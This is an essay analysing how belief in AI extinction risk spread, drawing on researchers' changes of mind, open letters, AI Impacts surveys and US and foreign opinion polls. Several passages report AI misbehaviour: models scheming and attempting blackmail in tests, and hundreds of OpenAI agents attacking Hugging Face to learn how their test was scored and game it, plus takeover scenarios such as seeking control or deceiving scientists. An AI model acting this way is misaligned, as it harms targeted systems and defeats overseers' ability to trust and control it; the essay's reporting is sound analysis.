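On 14 September, Trump telephoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that robots would not take over the world and that talk of AI escaping control was a hoax. Huang agreed and said they would not let a slowdown happen, and the audience applauded. Nvidia was then worth about $6 trillion, up from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023, mostly because AI companies were buying its chips as fast as it could supply them.

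## The believers' own account, and what surveys of AI researchers show

People who accept the extinction claim usually explain its spread more simply than their critics do. They say the argument is sound, most people ignored it while computers were weak, and more people listened once the machines improved and began to misbehave. If they are right, the belief needs no special explanation, such as a theory of memes, just as doctors' belief that smoking causes cancer needs none.

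Parts of the believers' account can be tested. If it is right, well-informed people with no ties to the founding communities should have changed their minds when new evidence appeared, and researchers who know the argument well should be more worried than those who don't.

### Two converts from outside

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. ChatGPT is a neural network. Neither Hinton nor Bengio came to the extinction claim through LessWrong or effective altruism.

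"I have suddenly switched my views," Hinton told *MIT Technology Review*. He had long thought that neural networks were inferior to brains and that machines might need up to 50 years to outsmart people. By 1 May 2023, when the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google, he had cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

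He gave his reasons at a conference two days later, which Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had far fewer connections than a human brain but seemed to contain about a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Many copies of a model can also run at once and share what each one learns, while a person who understands quantum mechanics can pass it on only by slow and painful teaching.

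Hinton also feared that somebody would let machines set their own subgoals, and that a machine would quickly notice that more control helps with other goals. Steve Omohundro had made much the same argument in 2008, so Hinton may have got this part from the network, directly or not, though his judgement of what the machines could do was his own. According to The Decoder (2023), he also said he knew of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones.

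Bengio described his change of mind in more detail in a blog post of 12 August 2023, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines whose goals differ from theirs. Bengio understood the argument "intellectually" but carried on as before, because he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away.

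When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it worked. GPT-4 was even better at reasoning, and the improvement probably came from more computing power, longer training and more or better data, without any new principle. Bengio had spent over two years on a method that might supply what was missing. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. As he read more about safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

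TIME reported that Bengio needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In a separate post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He doesn't sound like someone who took up the subject to feel important, the motive Gebru wondered about. But he also says that biases most likely affect his own thinking.

These two histories support only part of the believers' account. ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that machines were becoming capable sooner than expected, but not that a more capable machine would harm anyone. Bengio already knew the argument that it would, and had set it aside as a problem for the distant future until the new evidence made it urgent. LeCun watched the same models improve and was not persuaded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01 per cent. People also tend to remember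 a change of mind as more orderly than it was.

### Who signed the open letters

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out. The institute asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, and according to Brown, more than 27,000 other people had signed by early May. Hinton did not sign, and neither did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to stop such training.

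The Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May was a single sentence, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger had suggested the format because he thought a sentence would win broader agreement than a letter. This time Hinton signed, with Bengio and more than a hundred professors of AI, and so did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. An executive could sign the May statement without changing any plans, whereas the March letter had asked companies to make a sacrifice.

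According to a short text accompanying the statement, people still found it difficult to speak up about the most extreme risks. If so, some signatories had taken the claim seriously for years and only then felt able to say so in public.

The hundreds of public figures who called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025 included people from far outside computing, such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government for tools to slow development. Such tools could restrict their own employers, so their signatures are better evidence of real worry than an executive's signature was in May 2023. But the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues read it and declined to sign.

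### What believers cite, and what sceptics answer

Believers point to tests in which models have schemed or tried blackmail, and above all to the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They joined mainly to find out how the test they were taking was scored, so that they could game it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) called such behaviour "partly what AI doomers have worried about for a long time".

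The attack came at a good moment for the doomers. For most of the previous two years they had seemed to be losing the argument, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr summarised in Greek. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had told Martin Kaste of NPR in 2025 that people might become "a lot more spooked" if AI improved gradually enough for them to notice. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

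The believers' best point is that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of behaviour years before any machine was capable of it. The agents were trying to get a good score, and finding out how the scoring worked would help them. But they were taking a hacking test that required breaking into computers, so only the target was wrong.

Sceptics focus on how much more would have to happen after a break-in for everyone on Earth to die. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, responds to the scenario in which an AI designs a deadly virus by comparing the task to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing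 collapse. He says that if it were easy, drug design would be easy too.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that scientists already ask chatbots which experiments to run, so a much cleverer AI could trick a scientist into making the virus. His argument depends on AI becoming that clever, which is part of the dispute. Khlaaf's objection holds for extinction itself, but researchers can test some of the steps that lead to it, such as whether models resist being switched off.

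### Four surveys of AI researchers

Signatures and resignations show only the views of people who chose to speak, so surveys are needed to find out what other researchers think. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early one, a short questionnaire sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 replied. On average, they gave an 18 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, meaning an existential catastrophe. But two of the groups were made up of people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on AGI, and who were likely to be interested in the possibility already. The group drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in the field gave 8 per cent.

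AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley with ties to the AI safety community, has since run four larger surveys. Katja Grace, who leads them, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team write to every author they can reach from leading AI conferences and journals, rather than choosing experts themselves. They don't mention risk in the invitation, and they pay people to answer.

In the main question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table also gives the year by which researchers expected a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

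| When asked | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (different wording) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

In 2016 the team asked only about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, during the alarm over Coxon's resignation. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and kept 1,580 replies after removing people invited by mistake. It also reports that, across three versions of the extinction question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

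These researchers disagreed about what to do. When asked which worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted after the incidents of that summer, but the two questions are too different to measure any shift.

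The four surveys also weaken the claim that the belief spread among researchers in 2023. The median estimate was already 5 per cent in 2016, when prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng were dismissing the worry. Many researchers apparently thought the chance was small but real and saw no reason to bring it up.

### Wording, averages and the people who didn't answer

"Disempowerment" could mean a future in which everyone survives but machines make all the decisions. Someone who expects that future and thinks extinction impossible could still answer 50 per cent. The surveys therefore show how many researchers expect extinction or something about as bad, not how many accept the extinction claim itself.

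Small changes in wording also have large effects. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different versions of the question. One asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI, and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another asked only about cases caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098.

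Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. A larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers provides some support for this. In response to an open question about their concerns, only 3 per cent named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. Both results can be accurate, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about deepfakes. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 83 per cent were seriously concerned that AI would help to spread false information, while 46 per cent were seriously concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

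The choice of average also matters. The 2023 median was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent. A few high answers can produce such a gap. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, but the mean is 16.3 per cent, and the two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of the total. If the two researchers who said 5 now say 10, the median doubles while the mean rises by only one point, to 17.3.

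Something similar seems to have happened between the last two surveys, when the median doubled but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. A headline saying researchers think extinction is twice as likely as before would be true of the median but misleading about most researchers. IFLScience mistakenly reported the 2023 median as the mean, which made the average estimate look less than a third as high as it was.

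Nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey did not reply. About 760 people gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, which is half of those who answered but less than 4 per cent of those invited. If worried researchers were much more likely to reply than others, the true share could be far below half.

Grace gives good reasons to doubt that it is. In 2023 about 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. Only about 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 per cent, so the committed believers can't have produced that figure. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much expertise. Some of them may have written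 5 per cent as a convenient way of saying "unlikely", when one in a hundred thousand would have been nearer to what they meant.

The sample also misses many of the people who know the newest systems best, because AI Impacts uses publications to find researchers to survey, and the leading companies now publish less than they used to.

### Does knowing the argument produce the worry?

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this one. Believers can conclude that their colleagues are calm because they have never heard the argument.

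Concern could equally lead to familiarity. Someone who already fears AI will read about it and pick up the vocabulary, while someone who finds the idea silly won't bother. Something else might also produce both, such as working in an office where everyone uses the term and most people are worried. Field's cross-sectional survey questioned people only once, so it can show that familiarity and concern go together, but not which came first.

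The Harvard audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows both processes. Its median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, ten times that of the researchers in the 2023 survey. The event asked a slightly different question, about AI development that nobody impedes, but most of the gap must be due to worried people choosing to attend. The talk then raised the audience's median further. But people who know more about AI aren't always more worried. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders of the field gave a median of 25 per cent.

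Repeated surveys can at least show whether researchers' opinions changed when the evidence did. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If researchers in general had reacted as Bengio did, they would have expected powerful AI sooner and become more afraid of it. Their forecast for powerful AI did move from 2059 to 2047, but their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5 per cent and rose only in the following survey. The comparison is weaker than it looks because different people answer each time and AI Impacts widened its pool from two conferences to six venues in 2023. A better test would follow the same researchers for several years and record what they read. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's would be better still, with AI researchers as the participants and the full argument in place of headlines.

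Another way to test the believers' account is to look at what the two sides say. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which has had many AI researchers as guests. They used the models to break each speaker's opinion into a conclusion and its supporting premises, and to label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a value or a claim about cause and effect. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and looked for the premise where the disagreement began.

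| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what today's systems can do. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks good AIs could limit the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep changing themselves and that humanity would get no second chance.

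This fits the believers' picture of a disagreement about how the world works, and fits less well with the idea that the disagreement is mainly about values or faith. But Koçak and colleagues studied what people say on a podcast, which may not match how they came to believe it. Someone who picked up the extinction claim from friends could learn to recite the same premises.

This finding also casts doubt on the claim that events have settled the matter. If both sides can accept the same facts and still disagree, they may draw different lessons from the attack on Hugging Face. The interviews ended four months before the attack, so it is too early to say whether they have.

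### Why people who believe it build AI anyway

Critics sometimes argue that engineers who warn about AI can't mean it, because they keep building it. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, a level of risk he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, said he left because AI needs real government oversight. Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, and safety staff are over-represented, so their reasons may not be typical of engineers who work only on making models more powerful.

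A more common reason is that somebody else would build it anyway. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with this "normal excuse", as Fortune (2023) reported. Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realised that AI was coming whatever he did, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant". Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Kaste that if superintelligence will kill everyone and a rival is a week behind, a company that builds it first shortens humanity's existence by only that week. Miller has put off risky surgery for a potentially fatal brain condition because he expects that AI will soon either kill everyone or offer him a safer treatment.

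Others think the likely benefits are worth the risk. Amodei has pointed out that if the chance of catastrophe is 10 to 25 per cent, the chance that everything goes fine is 75 to 90 per cent. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at the leading laboratories off the record, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that some people think the technology is inevitable, and some want to get rich before AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people with nothing to sell.

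A few would not mind if machines took over. One influential figure told Sun he was more worried that humans, whom he called "the monkeys", would still be in charge. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the laboratories. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has publicly asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

Curiosity also draws researchers to potentially dangerous work. When people asked Hinton how he could do such work, he would quote Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, as saying that scientists go ahead when they see something "technically sweet", according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.

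Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of these people accept the argument without feeling it. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book, they point out that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. A 10 per cent chance is ten thousand times higher, but researchers discuss such figures casually. They also quote a remark Altman made shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there will be great companies". They don't think he was really picturing his friends dead. They admit they are guessing about other people's minds, but their guess would explain how someone can sincerely report a high p(doom) and then go back to work.

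The argument that AI development is inevitable is partly circular. Each company can say that its rivals would continue without it, but those rivals continue partly because they say the same about that company. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is a coordination problem and that any one of them could simply stop.

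## What polls show about the public's belief

Few voters have read Bostrom or trained a language model, so surveys of AI researchers reveal little about what the public thinks. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and extinction many times since 2023, but usually with different wording. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys cover a single point in time.

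### One question, repeated since 2023

The main exception on extinction is YouGov, a polling company that has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned | In the news beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | OpenAI releases GPT-4; an open letter calls for a pause |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | The same |
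| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Britain hosts an AI safety summit; OpenAI's board dismisses Altman |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | OpenAI releases its first "reasoning" model; Hinton wins a Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | 37% | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases a cheap rival to American models |
| June 2025 | 43% | Anthropic discloses that Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in tests |
| September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |

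The questions just before the extinction question in the first survey might have frightened people into their answers. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Within days YouGov ran a more careful version with 1,000 people. It moved the question about risks to the end, let people answer that AI could not possibly cause extinction, and listed AI among nine possible causes. Ten per cent chose "impossible", but 46 per cent were still concerned.

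Chance hardly affects the first result, because YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults. The later samples were much smaller. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 people that November, Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey of 1,110, and YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,112 in June. With samples of this size, each figure could be off by three or four points, so the changes from 46 to 43 and from 36 to 37 could be due to chance. The drop during 2024 and the rise in spring 2025 are probably real, though the rise is only just large enough to be confident about.

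The drop counts against believers' claim that people become worried as AI improves, since models got much better at reasoning in 2024 while fewer Americans were concerned. Science fiction and safety groups' funding don't easily explain the drop either, because memories of *The Terminator* didn't fade that year and the groups kept spending. An availability cascade fits better, because it can reverse when newspapers lose interest in a danger. The view that the industry spreads the fear could also explain the drop, since Altman was promising prosperity by September 2024.

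Concern about extinction may also just follow people's general opinion of AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. The question didn't mention extinction, but the answers show a similar dip and recovery. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the share who told YouGov that AI would be bad for society rose from 34 to 47 per cent, while concern about extinction rose from 36 to 43 per cent.

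The most recent figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026 the figure for liberals had risen by 19 points, while the figure for conservatives had barely changed, even though both groups had seen the same films and could read about the same attack on Hugging Face. If everyone else falls between the two groups, the overall figure is probably above the 46 per cent recorded in April 2023.

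### The polls of September 2026

Four other polls appeared in the three weeks or so after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Each had its own question.

| Pollster | Dates | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, for Politico | 13–15 September | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| YouGov, for CBS News | 16–18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
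| Ipsos, for Reuters | Ended 20 September | Whether AI companies do enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they don't |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Politico summarised its poll as showing that 63 per cent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That figure is the sum of the three answers in the table, as listed in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Russian site 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that a further 15 per cent saw a "very small" risk and 7 per cent saw none, which leaves about 15 per cent unsure. People who see a very small risk also think that AI could destroy humanity, so the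 headline figure could have been 78 per cent. It could equally have been 37 per cent if Politico had counted only people who thought the risk at least significant.

The Reuters and Quinnipiac polls measured different opinions, and it is a coincidence that both results were 73 per cent. Reuters's respondents were judging companies, and "serious harm" could include scams or unemployment, while Quinnipiac's were judging a threat to human survival. The Reuters poll also found that 73 per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

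Two of the polls also measured which kind of danger worried people more. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more worry about people using AI than about AI acting alone. So although most Americans were concerned about survival, only a third worried more about people losing control of AI, which is the danger in the core argument.

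These polls can't show how much Coxon's warning changed opinion, because none of the four organisations had a result for the same extinction question from before he resigned. They had asked some broader questions before. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In the Reuters poll, the share who said AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Most people had heard about the alarm, since 69 per cent had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. It seems to have had little immediate effect on their overall opinion of AI, though it may have changed what they thought about extinction.

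### "Concerned", "likely" and the habit of agreeing

In June 2025, YouGov found that 43 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI "will" end the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were concerned that it "could potentially" threaten human survival. The 30-point gap does not show that fear rose by that much, because more people would accept Quinnipiac's weaker wording even if nobody had changed their mind.

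Being concerned about something is also different from thinking it likely. A parent can be very concerned about a 1 per cent chance of losing a child. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, 62 per cent of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 per cent were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were close, at 44 and 46 per cent respectively.

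Naming a cause can make people more concerned, just as it raised researchers' estimates in the AI Impacts survey. Before YouGov named any cause, 43 per cent of respondents were concerned about the human race ending. When it then asked about nuclear weapons, 66 per cent were concerned that these would end the human race.

The most quoted figure before September 2026 came from a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov carried out for Yahoo in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would become too advanced for humans to control. But according to Android Central (2025), 61 per cent also thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". The last two figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of the sample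 must have called both outcomes likely. It seems likely that many respondents were agreeing with whatever they had just read, which pollsters call acquiescence, though a person could hold both views, because a machine doesn't have to be cleverer than people to escape their control.

The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. That is about half of Yahoo's figure from seven months earlier. Worry probably didn't fall that much, because other polls from the period show opinion of AI as bad as before or worse. The two surveys used different wording, and Yahoo's included adults who aren't registered to vote. The gap between them is larger than any change in YouGov's series.

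Answers also depend on the time frame. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with ties to effective altruism, asked 2,444 American adults questions modelled partly on YouGov's. Nine per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent thought so within 50. Rethink Priorities also found that 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all, but in the same month YouGov found 46 per cent concerned about it ending the human race. People who rarely think about AI can still say that extinction concerns them when a pollster asks about it.

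### How AI ranks beside nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

AI ranked fifth among the nine possible causes of human extinction in YouGov's April 2023 survey. About two-thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons and a similar share about world war, followed by 53 per cent about a pandemic, 52 per cent about climate change and 46 per cent about AI. An act of God and asteroids ranked just below AI, and a quarter of Americans were concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity.

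Respondents to that survey could say they were concerned about any number of causes, and one in ten said they were concerned about all nine. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) instead asked 1,128 people to pick up to three causes from a list of those most likely to bring about human extinction.

| Cause | Share picking it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
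| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
| The bees dying out | 11% |
| An alien invasion | 2% |

When people had to choose, aliens almost disappeared from the answers. AI lost much of its support but stayed in fifth place, so some of the people who name it seem to believe it is a real threat. Far fewer put it first. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of extinction in April 2023, about 4 per cent chose AI.

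Giving people a list of possible causes still reminds them that AI is an option. When people in a British survey had to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century without prompting, 9 per cent mentioned AI, 58 per cent climate change and 42 per cent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov held open-ended interviews about AI with people in Britain, 32 per cent brought up misuse, such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26 per cent ethics and fairness.

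### Party, age and knowledge of AI

Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers until recently. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. That August, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats picked AI as a cause of extinction. The gap could be chance, or it could reflect the limit of three choices per person, since 56 per cent of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better reasoning, compared 16 worries about AI that October and found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern.

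By September 2026 a gap had opened between Democrats and Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reported little difference between the parties in Politico's poll. In that poll, 17 per cent of both Trump and Harris voters from 2024 thought destruction almost certain, but adding the "significant" and "moderate" answers brings the totals to 61 per cent for Trump voters and 72 per cent for Harris voters. CBS found that opinions did not closely follow party, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the question.

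One possible cause is that Trump champions the AI industry. Liberals who distrust him may have come to distrust AI as well. Conservatives heard Trump call the danger a hoax while Steve Bannon called for action against it, and these conflicting messages would explain why their concern stayed level. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, the change came more from political loyalty than from argument.

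In 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 in YouGov's second survey were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more worried about most other threats, though not about nuclear weapons or world war. Yet only 30 per cent of under-30s told Gallup that year that AI did more harm than good, compared with 40 per cent of all adults. So at least among the young, the fear of extinction was more than a way of expressing dislike for AI. By 2026, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good had risen to 47 per cent.

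People who say they know more about AI tend to be more concerned about extinction. In December 2024, 49 per cent of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. In April 2023, the figure was 63 per cent among people who used AI tools often and 37 per cent among people who never did. Age could produce this pattern even if familiarity with AI doesn't cause fear. In August 2025, 34 per cent of under-30s said they understood very well what AI is, compared with 5 per cent of those aged 65 and over. These polls also measured how much people think they know, which may have little to do with what they actually know.

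Working in technology seems to matter less. In early 2026, 43 per cent of people who had worked in the industry told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all Americans. The question did not name AI, so it doesn't belong in the main series.

Frequent AI users fear some of its possible harms less than non-users do. Chapman University surveys Americans' fears each year, and in April 2026 it found that 46 per cent of weekly AI users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of people who never used it. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, said that AI had entered Americans' top ten fears for the first time. This doesn't show that fear had grown, because Chapman had not asked specifically about AI before.

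### Polls outside the United States

Comparable polls from other countries are scarce. Politico's pollsters questioned 12,407 people in six countries, and 72news.ru reports that 50.8 per cent in Britain, 50.2 per cent in Canada, 48.3 per cent in France, 47.7 per cent in the United States and 45.1 per cent in Germany saw a risk from AI. 72news.ru probably mislabelled these figures, because the American one matches the 48 per cent who favoured a pause in development, not the 63 per cent who saw at least a moderate risk. If the figures refer to a pause, support for it was very similar across the five countries. In Spain, 72news.ru reports, 39.8 per cent wanted development to continue.

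British readers had followed the same news. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after that September's warnings. Cave and colleagues had found several years before ChatGPT that the basic story was already familiar in Britain.

In Russia, Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in early November 2026 whether fears of AI getting out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) says that more than 60 per cent called them justified, but the two answers it lists, 18 and 41 per cent, add up to 59. Among people over 60, 68 per cent thought the fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30, whereas in America in 2023 younger people were more worried. Losing control of AI is not the same as extinction, so the Russian and American questions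 may have brought out different worries. Even so, the Russian results are a reason not to assume that young people are the most afraid everywhere.

### Votes, chatbots and regulation

In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, fewer than one might expect if a quarter sincerely believed it would kill everyone. 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and only about 2 per cent thought it likely and included AI. The magazine went too far in its headline when it wrote that the 25 per cent "don't care". A voter who can't pay the rent may reasonably put prices first, especially if the candidates don't differ on AI policy.

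Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks opinion could change quickly once people see AI's effects in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed beforehand that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court acted in 2022. His poll also came before Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face, so AI may have mattered to more voters by the autumn.

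The fear has not stopped people from using AI. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of people who had tried chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. YouGov (2026) found that the share of Americans who use AI tools at least weekly rose from 32 per cent in June 2025 to 37 per cent in the spring of 2026. But this is weak evidence that people don't mean what they tell pollsters. Giving up a chatbot is inconvenient and would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, just as a driver who worries about the climate would do almost nothing to slow climate change by selling the car.

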